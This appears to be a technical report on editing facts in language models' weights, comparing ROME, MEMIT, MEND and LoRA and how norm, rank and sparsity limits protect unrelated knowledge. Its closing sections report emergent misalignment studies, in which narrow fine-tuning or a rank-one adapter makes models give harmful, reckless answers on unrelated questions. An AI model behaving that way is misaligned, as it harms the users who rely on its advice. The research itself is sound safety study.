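# Limiting the size, rank and sparsity of weight edits to protect unrelated knowledge in language models

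## Weight edits, and how their success and side effects are measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Its factual answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A weight edit changes some of those numbers after training so that the model gives a new answer about one fact. Because a single weight usually affects answers about many facts, an edit can also damage answers and abilities it was not meant to change. Many editing methods therefore constrain the edit's rank (the number of independent directions in it), sparsity (the share of weights it leaves unchanged) or norm (its overall size).

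Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Gazi University, headquarters in, Ankara). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the CounterFact benchmark, in which one record replaces Ankara with Glasgow. After a good edit, the model completes "The headquarters of Gazi University is in" with "Glasgow", even when the prompt is reworded. It should also place the headquarters in the United Kingdom, because Glasgow is there. The model must still place the Turkish Red Crescent in Ankara and describe Gazi University as a university, and it must be as good at arithmetic or programming as it was before.

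In *Modifying Memories in Transformer Models*, Zhu, Rawat and colleagues (2020) set out the task of changing chosen facts while preserving the rest. They explained that retraining is impractical for a small correction, because somebody would have to find and rewrite every passage in the training data that supports the old fact, and then pay for the training run. Even then, the new model would learn the corrected fact no more reliably than any other. Fine-tuning, which means continuing the training on a few sentences that state the new fact, takes little compute. But when Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned without any constraint, accuracy on the unmodified facts fell to almost zero.

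Cost is still a reason to edit a model rather than retrain it. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, call full retraining prohibitive and describe editing as a way to absorb corrections in minutes. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025), in *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, measured between about 2 and 9 seconds per edit on Llama 3 8B, an 8-billion-weight model. Another option is to leave the weights alone and keep corrections in an external memory or add-on module. Kwon and colleagues grant that this is safe by construction, but it adds work to every query and cannot remove the old information from the model. Someone who only needs a corrected answer may reasonably prefer this option.

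### The matrix that editors change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries one vector per token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds two things to that vector: the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Writing h for the vector, a for the attention output and m for the feed-forward output, layer l computes

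h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l).

The final vector, from which the model predicts the next token, is therefore the starting vector plus everything the layers have added.

A feed-forward block contains two matrices. The first widens the input vector, usually fourfold, and a nonlinear function then sets many of the resulting entries to zero or near zero. The second matrix, called W from here on, maps the result back to the original width. Most editing methods change W.

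In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) found that feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, behave like a memory with thousands of entries. Each entry has a key in the first matrix and a value in the second. The key responds to some pattern in the text, such as phrases that end with a range of times. In the upper layers, the value tends to favour words likely to come next. In the 16-layer model they studied, a typical input activated hundreds of the 4,096 entries in a layer.

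For editing, Meng and colleagues adopted a coarser picture. They treat the whole vector k that enters W as the key, and the whole output v = Wk as the value. (The keys and values inside attention blocks are a separate matter.) When the model reads the last token of "Gazi University", the vector entering W in a middle layer stands for that university, and the output carries properties of it. An edit adds a matrix ΔW, which gives

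(W + ΔW)k = Wk + ΔWk.

The editor wants a ΔW that changes the output for Gazi University's key to one that leads to "Glasgow". ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), by Meng and colleagues, computes such a matrix directly with a formula. Its successor MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), also uses a formula, but it can edit thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

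ΔW applies to every key that passes through the layer, not only the intended one. For any other key k, whether it comes from text about the Turkish Red Crescent or from a line of computer code, the edit adds ΔWk to the layer's output, and later layers take the altered sum as input. This added term causes the side effects, and limits on rank, sparsity and norm are meant to control it.

### LoRA: an update built from two thin matrices

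An editor can instead learn ΔW by gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure of ordinary training, and fix its form in advance. The best-known form is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, designed to make fine-tuning cheaper. The original matrix W₀ stays as it is, and training adjusts only two thin matrices whose product is the update:

W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ is a d × n matrix, then B is d × r and A is r × n, with r far smaller than d or n. The update therefore has rank at most r. In the model that Geva and colleagues studied, the second feed-forward matrix is 1,024 × 4,096, so it has about 4.2 million entries. With r = 8, B and A together have 40,960 entries, roughly 1% as many.

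Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves as before. A factor α/r, where α is a constant, scales the update. After training, one can permanently add the scaled update to W₀, so the model runs no slower than the original.

Hu and colleagues found that an r of one or two can suffice on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. However, they were adapting models to whole tasks and changed only the attention matrices, not the feed-forward blocks. Their result is encouraging for one-fact edits to W, but it is not direct evidence about them.

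### Rank, sparsity and three norms

An update with the rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) has rank two, because neither row is a multiple of the other. One of its four entries is zero, so its sparsity is 25%.

The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, which here is √(9 + 0 + 16 + 25) = √50, or about 7.07. The largest-entry norm, which many papers write as L-infinity, is 5.

The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The vector (1, 1), of length 1.41, becomes (3, 9), of length 9.49, a stretch of 6.71. The matrix stretches no other direction more, so its spectral norm is 6.71. The perpendicular vector (1, −1) becomes (3, −1), a stretch of 2.24. These two factors are the singular values of the matrix, and their squares, 45 and 5, add to the 50 under the square root in the Frobenius norm.

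Low rank and sparsity do not imply each other, and neither limits the size of an update. Multiplying the column (1, 2) by the row (3, 4) gives a matrix with the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8). This matrix has rank one but no zeros, so a rank-one edit can alter every weight in W. A large square matrix that is non-zero everywhere on its diagonal and zero elsewhere is very sparse but has the highest possible rank. Multiplying an update by 100 does not change its rank or its zeros, but makes every norm 100 times as large.

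The three norms are tied more closely to one another. The largest entry never exceeds the spectral norm, and the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, so a cap on the Frobenius norm also caps the other two. In the other direction the tie is loose when the matrix is large:

| Update of 4,096 by 4,096 entries | Rank | Zero entries | Largest entry | Spectral norm | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
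| 0.001 everywhere | 1 | none | 0.001 | 4.096 | 4.096 |
| 0.001 on the diagonal, 0 elsewhere | 4,096 | 99.98% | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.064 |

Both updates satisfy the same bound on the largest entry, but the first can change an output 4,096 times as much as the second because its thousands of tiny changes all shift the output in the same direction. The choice of norm therefore matters as much as the value of the bound.

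### What the tests ask

De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021), in *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed to measure whether the edit took hold, whether it carried over to equivalent questions, and whether the other predictions stayed put. Later work kept these measures, under shifting names, and added two more. For the Gazi University edit they look like this:

| Measure | Example prompt | Answer wanted after the edit |
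|---|---|---|
| Edit success (efficacy, reliability) | The headquarters of Gazi University is in | Glasgow |
| Generalisation (paraphrase score) | Gazi University is headquartered in | Glasgow |
| Locality (specificity, neighbourhood score) | The headquarter of Turkish Red Crescent is located in | Ankara |
| Portability | In which country does Gazi University have its headquarters? | United Kingdom |
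| General ability | Pens cost 3 dollars each. How much do seven pens cost? | 21 dollars |

The first three prompts come from the CounterFact record, and the other two are illustrations. CounterFact has 21,919 records, each typically with one edit, two rewordings and ten "neighbourhood" prompts. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects that share the original answer (here, other organisations based in Ankara). Meng and colleagues chose them because an edit is most likely to damage facts about similar subjects. The new facts are deliberately false. A model may already give a true answer fairly high probability, which makes the edit look easier than it is, whereas "Glasgow" starts out improbable.

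CounterFact scores an edit by comparing the probabilities that the edited model gives to the new answer and the old one. Edit success is the share of records in which the new answer is more probable, and generalisation is the same share on the rewordings. Locality is the share of neighbours for which the old answer, which is still correct for them, is more probable. An overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, which drops sharply if any one of them is low.

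Before any edit, GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, scored 22.2% on edit success and 78.1% on locality, so a locality score near 78% is as good as one can expect after an edit. Plain fine-tuning of one layer raised edit success to 100% but cut locality to 40.4%. ROME also reached 100% edit success and kept locality at 75.4%.

None of these three scores depends on what the model writes. If the edited model gave "Glasgow" a probability of 2%, "Ankara" 1% and some irrelevant word 60%, the edit would count as a success. CounterFact has separate tests for generated text. One measures how closely the text resembles reference articles, and another, generation entropy, falls when the text becomes repetitive. The two kinds of test can give very different results. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J on 10,000 CounterFact edits, edit success was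 99.4%, but generation entropy fell from 622 to 294, which they describe as a complete failure of generation.

The other standard benchmark, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions and answers. One record contains a question about the year the Panzer 58, a tank, entered service, a rewording of that question, and an unrelated question about the end of the Wave Hill walk-off. The correct answer must be the model's top prediction, which is a stricter test than being more probable than one alternative. In the version that Meng and colleagues used, the facts to insert are true. Locality is the accuracy on the unrelated question. GPT-2 XL scored only 24.2% on it both before and after editing with ROME, so there was no measurable loss, at least on questions so remote from the edit.

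Other papers compute locality differently. *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) counts how often the edited model's predictions match those it made before the edit, whether or not they were correct, and *KLOD* (2026) does the same token by token. A mistake that survives the edit therefore counts as a success, whereas it would count as a failure under an accuracy score. De Cao and colleagues had earlier argued for preserving predictions regardless of correctness, since the operators of a deployed system may have analysed and tested them at length. Both conventions are defensible, but equally harmless edits may score 95% under one and 24% under the other.

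Many recent papers also use teacher forcing, in which the evaluator feeds the model the correct beginning of the answer and checks only whether its next token is right. A model can therefore get partial credit for an answer it would never have begun on its own. *Merging Methods for Multilingual Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2026) uses teacher forcing to score edit success, generalisation, locality and portability.

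Yao and colleagues introduced portability and added it to zsRE. In one of their examples, an edit changes the university Watts Humphrey attended from Trinity College to the University of Michigan, and the test question is which city he lived in as a student. The answer should change from Dublin to Ann Arbor. They also tested aliases of the subject and questions that reverse the relation. With ROME on GPT-J, 99% of the zsRE edits succeeded, but the edited model correctly answered only 51% of the questions that needed one further step of reasoning.

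There is no agreed test of general ability. After every 1,000 edits, Gupta and colleagues test the model on six tasks, including MMLU exam questions, sentiment detection and paraphrase detection. *KLOD* averages scores on five tasks, including translation and GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren. Because the locality score uses facts much like the edited ones, the choice of tasks can determine whether the damage is detected at all. Kwon and colleagues made 20,000 edits to Qwen3-8B with AlphaEdit, a method related to MEMIT that uses sample text to determine what to protect. The edited model scored 10.9% on GSM8K when the sample was the customary Wikipedia text and 79.9% when it was text the model itself had generated.

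## Why a smaller change to the weights should disturb less, and when it does not

An editor who wants to protect other facts could make that a condition of the edit: the model must learn the new fact without getting noticeably worse on the rest. Zhu and colleagues wrote this ideal as a constrained optimisation problem. Let θ₀ be the original weights, θ the edited ones, and L(x; θ) the loss on a text x, which is high when the model gives the right continuation a low probability. With m texts that state the new facts and n texts that support the facts to keep, the task is to

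minimise (1/m) Σ L(x; θ) subject to (1/n) Σ [L(x′; θ) − L(x′; θ₀)] ≤ δ,

where x runs over the new texts and x′ over the old ones. The constant δ is the average rise in loss that the editor will accept.

The idea is older than language models. Ruiz de Angulo and Torras (1995), in *On-Line Learning with Minimal Degradation in Feedforward Networks*, stated the same two demands in the opposite order. They required the network to encode the new pattern perfectly and, subject to that, to keep its error on the earlier patterns as low as possible.

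Both versions need the old data. The larger of Zhu and colleagues' two benchmarks had about 1.28 million training texts for 34,039 facts, and the optimiser would have to keep checking the loss on them. For a modern model, nobody has a full list of what it knows. Zhu and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a much cheaper one:

minimise (1/m) Σ L(x; θ) subject to ‖θ − θ₀‖ ≤ δ.

δ now limits how far the edited weights can move from the original weights θ₀, rather than how much the loss can rise. This substitution relies on the loss being continuous in the weights, so that close to θ₀ the loss on any old text is close to its original value. However, continuity does not determine how small δ must be. If δ is too small, the model does not learn the new facts. If it is too large, the constraint has no effect and the model forgets nearly everything else, as in unconstrained fine-tuning.

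### What a small norm guarantees

For a single matrix W the argument can be made exact. An edit adds ΔWk to the layer's output for the key k, and by the definition of the spectral norm, written ‖ΔW‖₂,

‖ΔWk‖ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ ‖k‖.

If the weight change has a spectral norm of 0.01 and the key has length 2, the layer's output moves by at most 0.02, whatever the text is about. A cap on the Frobenius norm gives the same guarantee, and a cap on the largest entry gives a far weaker one.

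The main attraction of a norm bound is that this inequality needs no data about other facts. But it only covers the output of one layer, and later layers can amplify a small shift or cancel it. The model's answer also depends on which candidate scores highest, so a tiny shift can change the answer if two candidates were nearly tied, while a much larger one may not change it if the model was confident. De Cao and colleagues found that when they edited a model that judged claims true or false, the predictions that flipped by mistake were mostly ones the original model had been uncertain about. They found that models that generate text were even more sensitive, because a slight change in the weights can reorder the candidate answers.

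### The smallest edit that works

Suppose the layer returns the wrong output for the key k*, and let r be the change in output that would correct it. In the Gazi University example, k* is the university's key and r is the change from an output that leads to "Ankara" to one that leads to "Glasgow". The edit ΔW must satisfy ΔWk* = r.

One can find the smallest such matrix row by row. Row i, multiplied by k*, must give the i-th entry of r. Any part of the row at right angles to k* makes the row longer without contributing to that product, so the shortest possible row points along k*. Stacking these rows gives

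ΔW = r k*ᵀ / ‖k*‖².

This matrix has rank one, and its spectral and Frobenius norms both equal ‖r‖/‖k*‖. By the inequality above, no update that produces r can be smaller in either norm.

Now let ‖r‖ = 1 and ‖k*‖ = 2. The floor is 0.5, so any bound below that rules out the full edit in this layer, however long training lasts. With a bound of 0.4, for example, the output can move by at most 0.8. That may still be enough to change the answer, since r is only the editor's estimate of what the edit needs. The editor can also spread the edit across several layers, as MEMIT does.

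The floor for the largest entry is the largest entry of r divided by the sum of the absolute entries of k*. Suppose k* has 4,096 entries of size 1/32 and r has 1,024 entries of size 1/32. Their lengths are again 2 and 1, but the floor is now 1/4,096, or about 0.00024, so a value of δ chosen for one norm can't be reused for another.

The formula also gives the side effect on any other key k:

ΔWk = r (k*·k) / ‖k*‖².

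If k and k* have the same length, the fraction equals the cosine of the angle between them. A key whose cosine with k* is 0.6 receives 60% of the change intended for Gazi University. Shrinking the update does not alter this share. If the update is halved, the edited fact gets half of r and its neighbour gets 30% of r, so the neighbour is safer only because the edit is weaker.

To reduce the share, the editor has to make a larger update. The table shows this with two-dimensional keys, comparing the smallest edit with another that also produces exactly r for the edited fact. In each case, ΔW is the column r times the row shown.

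| Key | Row (0.5, 0), norm 0.5 | Row (0.5, −0.375), norm 0.625 |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 0), the edited fact | 100% of r | 100% of r |
| (1.2, 1.6), at cosine 0.6 | 60% of r | 0 |
| (0, 2), at cosine 0 | 0 | −75% of r |

The second edit is 25% larger than the smallest edit and does not change the neighbouring fact, but it disturbs a third fact that the smallest edit does not affect. Which edit does less harm depends on how often the model processes each key. If keys like the second are common and keys like the third are rare, a norm bound of 0.55 rules out the less harmful edit and allows the more harmful one.

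If keys pointed evenly in all directions, the average squared disturbance from an edit would be proportional to the edit's squared Frobenius norm, so the smallest edit would also be the least harmful on average. But real keys are not spread evenly. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *FisherEdit*, examined the keys of background text in one layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that only a few dozen directions passed the threshold at which AlphaEdit treats a direction as occupied by existing knowledge.

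Even nearly unrelated keys receive a small part of the change. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) applied the same rank-one formula to keys that point in almost random directions. The typical cosine between two such keys is about 1/√d, where d is the number of entries in each key, so with d = 4,096 about 1.6% of the change reaches a typical unrelated key. If the model stores more features than it has dimensions, no correction can cancel all these small disturbances at once. In Guo's tests on Llama-2 7B with ROME, the model retained 99.1% of 5,000 trivia facts after one edit, 90.8% after ten and 58.1% after fifty.

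Guo also derived a limit of about 13 edits for that model, but this figure deserves less confidence. The formula adds up the disturbances as if they were all in the same direction, although random ones would partly cancel. The limit also depends on a tolerance that Guo calibrated to the point where trivia retention visibly drops. Raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.15 raises the limit from 6 to 19 edits.

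### Equal norms, unequal harm

The remaining gap in the argument lies between the weights and the predictions. A common measure of how far predictions have moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives each possible answer y the probability p(y) and the edited model gives it q(y), the divergence is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)].

The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly and positive otherwise. If the original model splits its probability 90 to 10 between two answers and the edited model splits it evenly, the divergence is about 0.37.

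Yang and colleagues define the cost of an edit to other knowledge as the average KL divergence over a set of reference texts, and then ask how this cost grows as the update moves away from zero. Without an update the cost is zero. It cannot fall below zero, so its slope at that point is zero too, and the first term that matters is the quadratic one. Writing u for the entries of ΔW strung out as one long vector,

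cost ≈ ½ uᵀFu.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive the predictions are to changes in the weights. Zhu and colleagues derived the same expression from the loss constraint. They assumed that the original weights already minimise the loss on the facts to keep, which removes the first-order term from their derivation too.

F is far too large to compute in full. For a matrix of 1,024 by 4,096 entries it would have about 18 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues keep only its diagonal, which leaves

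cost ≈ ½ Σ Fᵢⱼ (ΔWᵢⱼ)².

The disturbance from changing a weight now depends on its Fisher information as well as the size of the change. Suppose one weight has Fisher information 100 and another has 0.01. Changing either by 0.1 gives an update of the same norm, but the disturbance is 0.5 for the first and 0.00005 for the second. A Frobenius-norm bound treats every weight the same. It still gives some protection when changes are small, since the disturbance cannot exceed half the largest eigenvalue of F times the squared norm. But that limit is reached only in the most sensitive direction, so an editor who relies on it must keep every edit small enough for the worst case.

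The diagonal version can also mislead, because it ignores how weight changes combine. Suppose two weights feed the same output, so that all four entries of their Fisher matrix are 1. The full matrix gives a disturbance of 0.02 when both weights rise by 0.1, but zero when one rises and the other falls by 0.1, because the effects cancel. The diagonal formula gives 0.01 in both cases.

Zhu and colleagues tried an approximate Fisher limit, which has a better theoretical basis than a plain cap on the largest change to any single weight, but it did not outperform the cap. They computed the Fisher estimate on batches of 128 texts, which may have made it less accurate, because gradients from different texts partly cancel when they are averaged before squaring. Yang and colleagues process each text separately, and their method improves on AlphaEdit in most of their comparisons.

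### Constraining the outputs instead

De Cao and colleagues concluded that an editor should constrain the model's outputs directly. They argued that a language model is a highly nonlinear function of its weights, so a minimal change to the weights can produce completely different outputs for many inputs. A norm constraint also ignores how the model is built and what each weight does.

One test of this used a neural network as the editor, which takes the fact to change as input and predicts the weight update. One version was trained to keep the KL divergence on other inputs below a margin, and another to keep the L2 norm of the update small (for a single matrix, this is the Frobenius norm).

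| Constraint during training | Fact-checking: edit success | Fact-checking: other predictions kept | Question answering: edit success | Question answering: other predictions kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 norm of the update | 99.1% | 45.1% | 99.1% | 46.7% |
| KL divergence on other inputs | 98.8% | 98.1% | 94.7% | 98.7% |

The fact-checking model only chooses between true and false, so random guessing would match about half of its original answers. The norm-constrained editor preserved slightly fewer than that.

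This is strong evidence against relying on the norm when training such an editor, but weaker evidence against norm bounds in general. The two versions did not produce updates of equal size, and only the KL version received a training signal about other inputs. In the same study, ordinary fine-tuning of all layers preserved 67.6% of the other question-answering predictions without a constraint and 95.6% with a cap on how much any weight could change, but edit success fell from 100% to 80.7% with the cap.

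Unlike the norm ball, a constraint on outputs requires sampling other inputs, which De Cao and colleagues had to do throughout training. For generated text, they could compute the divergence only over a short list of likely answers, because the number of possible answers is unlimited. The constraint also gives no direct protection to knowledge that the sample does not represent.

### Does the size of a change predict forgetting?

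In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared how well measures of weight change and measures of output change predict forgetting. They wanted to know why reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones, causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning on answers from other sources.

The comparison used a toy network with three layers. They first trained it to recognise handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many output distributions could score perfectly. They measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. For each candidate predictor of forgetting, they fitted a quadratic curve and reported R², the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

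| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original model, on the new task | 0.96 |
| Total variation distance between outputs, on the new task | 0.80 |
| Spectral norm of the weight change | 0.58 |
| L2 norm of the weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| L2 norm of the change in activations | 0.55 |
| L1 norm of the weight change (sum of absolute changes) | 0.34 |

The size of a weight change is thus informative, but it leaves much forgetting unexplained. Shenfeld and colleagues saw some large changes without forgetting and some small ones with it. Rank could not explain the differences, because every training method produced full-rank changes. Sparsity could not explain them either, because reinforcement learning had seemed to change few weights only when a low-precision number format rounded the smallest changes away. With a more precise format, the sparsity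 disappeared and performance stayed the same.

The Fisher-weighted norm scored no better than the spectral norm, even though Shenfeld and colleagues computed the Fisher information on the old task. This result fits poorly with the theory above. One possible reason is that the quadratic approximation holds only near the original weights, but they trained the toy network to convergence.

The researchers supported the role of KL divergence with an experiment as well as a correlation. They worked out which labels would give perfect accuracy with the least divergence from the original model, and supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was weaker but still clear, with an R² of 0.71.

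*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a weaker connection, in which more divergence did not always mean more forgetting. Across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL divergence and the drop on other tasks was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27% of the variation. Each divergence estimate used 100 examples, so noise may partly explain the weaker correlation.

Neither result carries over easily to a single-fact edit. The toy task allowed many correct solutions, some close to the original model's behaviour and some far from it. A CounterFact edit allows very little choice, because the model must change its answer from "Ankara" to "Glasgow". Every successful edit therefore shifts the predictions on the edited prompt considerably, so divergence on that prompt can hardly distinguish a clean edit from a damaging one. An editor would have to measure the divergence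 on other prompts.

Research on emergent misalignment gives another reason to look beyond the size of a change. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can lead it to give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct for activation directions that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Adding these directions to the original model's activations produced misaligned answers in up to 45.4% of cases, while a random vector of the same norm had no such effect. Nadaf also built a separate set of eight directions in the weights from the weight updates of three models that narrow fine-tuning had made misaligned. The total curvature of the loss along these directions was about seven times that along eight random directions, so equally small steps along them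 raise the loss about seven times as much on average.

Nadaf also found that removing the reckless-speaker directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Applying the same projection to the weight gradients made no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). This fits De Cao and colleagues' argument for constraining what the model computes, although constraining the activations also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the fine-tuning would otherwise have taught.

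Unlike Shenfeld and colleagues and Nadaf, Yang and colleagues edited single facts. They tested AlphaEdit, which combines a projection away from occupied directions with a penalty on the squared norm of the update. Switching off the projection changed the results very little over most of the range they tried. Raising the weight of the norm penalty from 0.00001 to 10 greatly improved edit success, generalisation and locality. Controlling the size of updates clearly matters when edits follow one another. But with a weak penalty the model failed on the new facts as well as the old ones, so the experiment shows that the penalty keeps the procedure stable, not that the smaller of two successful edits does less damage.

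## Choosing the rank of an update

The minimum-norm edit for a single fact and the edit that ROME computes both have rank one, so rank is no basis for choosing between them. Their rows point in different directions, and the direction determines how much each edit disturbs the model's handling of other text.

### How ROME computes its edit

ROME needs a key, a target value and statistics about ordinary text. To find the key k* for Gazi University, Meng and colleagues place short random texts before the name, run each text with the name through the model, and average the vectors that enter W at the name's last token. Leaving out the random texts lowered the overall CounterFact score on GPT-2 XL from 89.2 to 86.1.

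The target value v* is a layer output that leads the model to predict "Glasgow". With the weights fixed, gradient descent searches for v* by substituting a trial vector for the layer's output at the last token of the name and adjusting that vector for up to 20 steps to make "Glasgow" more probable. A KL penalty keeps the predictions after "Gazi University is a" close to the original ones, so that the model still treats the subject as a university. The edit must then change the layer's output by r = v* − Wk*. Only weight decay (a mild penalty on size) and early stopping limit the length of r, not the rank of the edit.

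The statistics are a matrix C, the average of kkᵀ over 100,000 keys from Wikipedia. It records how strongly ordinary text uses each direction. ROME looks for the update that gives ΔWk* = r with the smallest average of ‖ΔWk‖² over ordinary keys. The solution is

ΔW = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*).

The derivation assumes that W already stores the old keys and values with the least possible squared error. Any update then raises that error by exactly the sum of the squared changes it makes to the outputs for the old keys. When the update has only one condition to meet, every row of the best update is a multiple of C⁻¹k*, so the rank-one form follows from the calculation, not from a limit the editor imposed. If ordinary text used all directions equally, the formula would give the minimum-norm edit.

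Suppose keys have two entries and the output has one. Let C = diag(4, 1), so the entries of ordinary keys are uncorrelated and have mean squares of 4 and 1. The edit must raise the output for the key k* = (1, 1) by 1. Since C⁻¹k* = (0.25, 1) and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* = 1.25, ROME's update is (0.2, 0.8). For ordinary keys, the average squared change in output from an update (x, y) is 4x² + y².

| Update | Change for k* | Norm | Average squared disturbance |
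|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5), the smallest | 1 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
| (0.2, 0.8), ROME's | 1 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

All three updates have rank one and make the same correction, but the worst disturbs ordinary text five times as much as the best. ROME uses a 17% larger weight change to reduce the disturbance by 36%.

How well this protects unrelated knowledge depends on the sample used to compute C. An average over Wikipedia tokens gives little weight to the few keys that represent other organisations in Ankara.

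### Several facts in one update

A rank-one update moves every output along the same line, by an amount that depends on the key. Suppose one edit must move the output for Gazi University towards "Glasgow" and another must move the output for Michael Jordan towards "baseball". These changes normally point in different directions, so a single layer needs a rank-two update to make both.

MEMIT handles the general case. It stacks the keys of the new facts as the columns of a matrix K₁ and the changes they need as the columns of R, and computes

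ΔW = R K₁ᵀ (λC + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

R has one column per fact, so the rank of the update can grow with the batch size until it reaches the smaller dimension of W. In GPT-J that dimension is 4,096, so a batch of 10,000 facts can produce a full-rank update.

ROME enforces its one new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT balances new facts against old ones. The constant λ sets the weight of the old facts and acts like a count of ordinary keys. Meng and colleagues give 15,000 as a typical value. In the two-dimensional example, λ = 1 would produce 56% of the needed change and λ = 0.1 would produce 93%.

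MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers, six of them in GPT-J. It first finds the vector that the last of these layers should output. It then edits the first layer to supply a sixth of the missing change, runs the model again because this edit has altered the inputs of later layers, and edits the second layer to supply a fifth of what is still missing. This continues until the sixth layer supplies the remainder. MEMIT spreads the change because Zhu and colleagues found that smaller weight changes are safer. If the keys have the same length in every layer, six minimum-norm edits of one-sixth strength have a combined Frobenius norm 41% as large as that of one full edit. However, a neighbour whose key has a cosine of 0.6 with the edited key in all six layers still receives about 60% of the change in total.

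When Meng and colleagues edited 10,000 zsRE facts into GPT-J with MEMIT, edit success was 96.7% and accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 27.0% to 26.6%. When they made the same edits one at a time with ROME, edit success was 21.0% and accuracy on unrelated questions fell to 0.9%. Rank does not explain this gap, since 10,000 rank-one edits can also add up to a full-rank change. MEMIT solved for all the facts together and edited six layers instead of one.

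Even a single edit may need a higher rank if its answer is long. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin et al., 2021) introduced MEND, a set of small networks that learn to turn a fine-tuning gradient into a better weight update. The gradient of a weight matrix has rank one for a single token. MEND transforms each token's gradient separately and adds the results, so the final update has a rank of around 10, or even 100.

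Mitchell and colleagues contrasted this with KnowledgeEditor, a learned editor from De Cao and colleagues that multiplies the gradient entry by entry by a rank-one mask and adds a rank-one offset. They suggested that this form is too restrictive for edits that carry much information, such as a new ten-token continuation of a Wikipedia passage.

| Edit success | KnowledgeEditor | MEND |
|---|---|---|
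| Ten-token continuation, distilGPT-2 (82 million weights) | 25% | 86% |
| Ten-token continuation, GPT-J (6 billion) | 1% | 88% |
| Short answer, BART-base (139 million) | 98% | 98% |
| Short answer, T5-XL (2.8 billion) | 3% | 88% |

The results for the two small models fit the explanation. But KnowledgeEditor also failed on short answers in T5-XL, so something other than the amount of information must matter too. A rank-one mask only rescales the rows and columns of the gradient. The masked gradient can keep its full rank, so the limit applies to the editor's correction of the gradient, not to the update. KnowledgeEditor also takes the text of the edit as input, while MEND takes the gradient. The comparison therefore supports using a more flexible editor, but it does not show which rank an update needs.

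### What r fixes in LoRA, and what it leaves free

In LoRA, the editor sets the maximum rank r before training. The update BA multiplies a key by the r rows of A, then uses the r results to combine the columns of B. The update can therefore respond to at most r independent directions in the keys and move the outputs in at most r independent directions.

If keys have 4,096 entries and r is 8, the update has no effect on keys in a 4,088-dimensional subspace, but few keys lie entirely inside it. A key in a random direction has about 4.4% of its length in any given eight-dimensional subspace, and BA acts on that part. Keys related to the edit may overlap much more with the subspace BA acts on, because gradient descent moves the rows of A along the keys of the training text. BA is also usually dense, so the edit changes nearly every weight in W unless the factors are sparse too.

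Choosing r does not determine the directions learned in training, the number of layers that receive an adapter (a pair of matrices A and B), or the size of the update. The size depends partly on the scaling constant α, because the product of A and B is usually multiplied by α/r. This factor is 256 for a rank-one adapter with α = 256 and 2 for a rank-32 adapter with α = 64. Lowering r without changing α increases the factor and may make the update larger.

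*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) trained models in narrow behaviours, such as writing insecure code or making risky economic choices, and tested whether they could then describe those behaviours. A rank-one adapter on the second feed-forward matrix of a single layer, the W of this report, performed about as well as rank-32 adapters on all modules, except for a small gap on a more complex conversational game. The comparison somewhat favours the rank-one adapter because its scores come from the best-performing layer for each task.

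### Rank-one adapters with broad effects

A rank-one adapter can change a model's behaviour beyond the task it was trained on. In 2025 Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment, the effect that Nadaf later studied, with such an adapter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-one adapter, α = 256 and a dataset of risky financial advice. They collected 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply once training began.

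Rao and colleagues doubt how robust the phenomenon is. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to realign the model and keep it aligned through a second round of bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. This affects conclusions about how easily the damage can be reversed, but not the evidence that a rank-one update can have broad effects.

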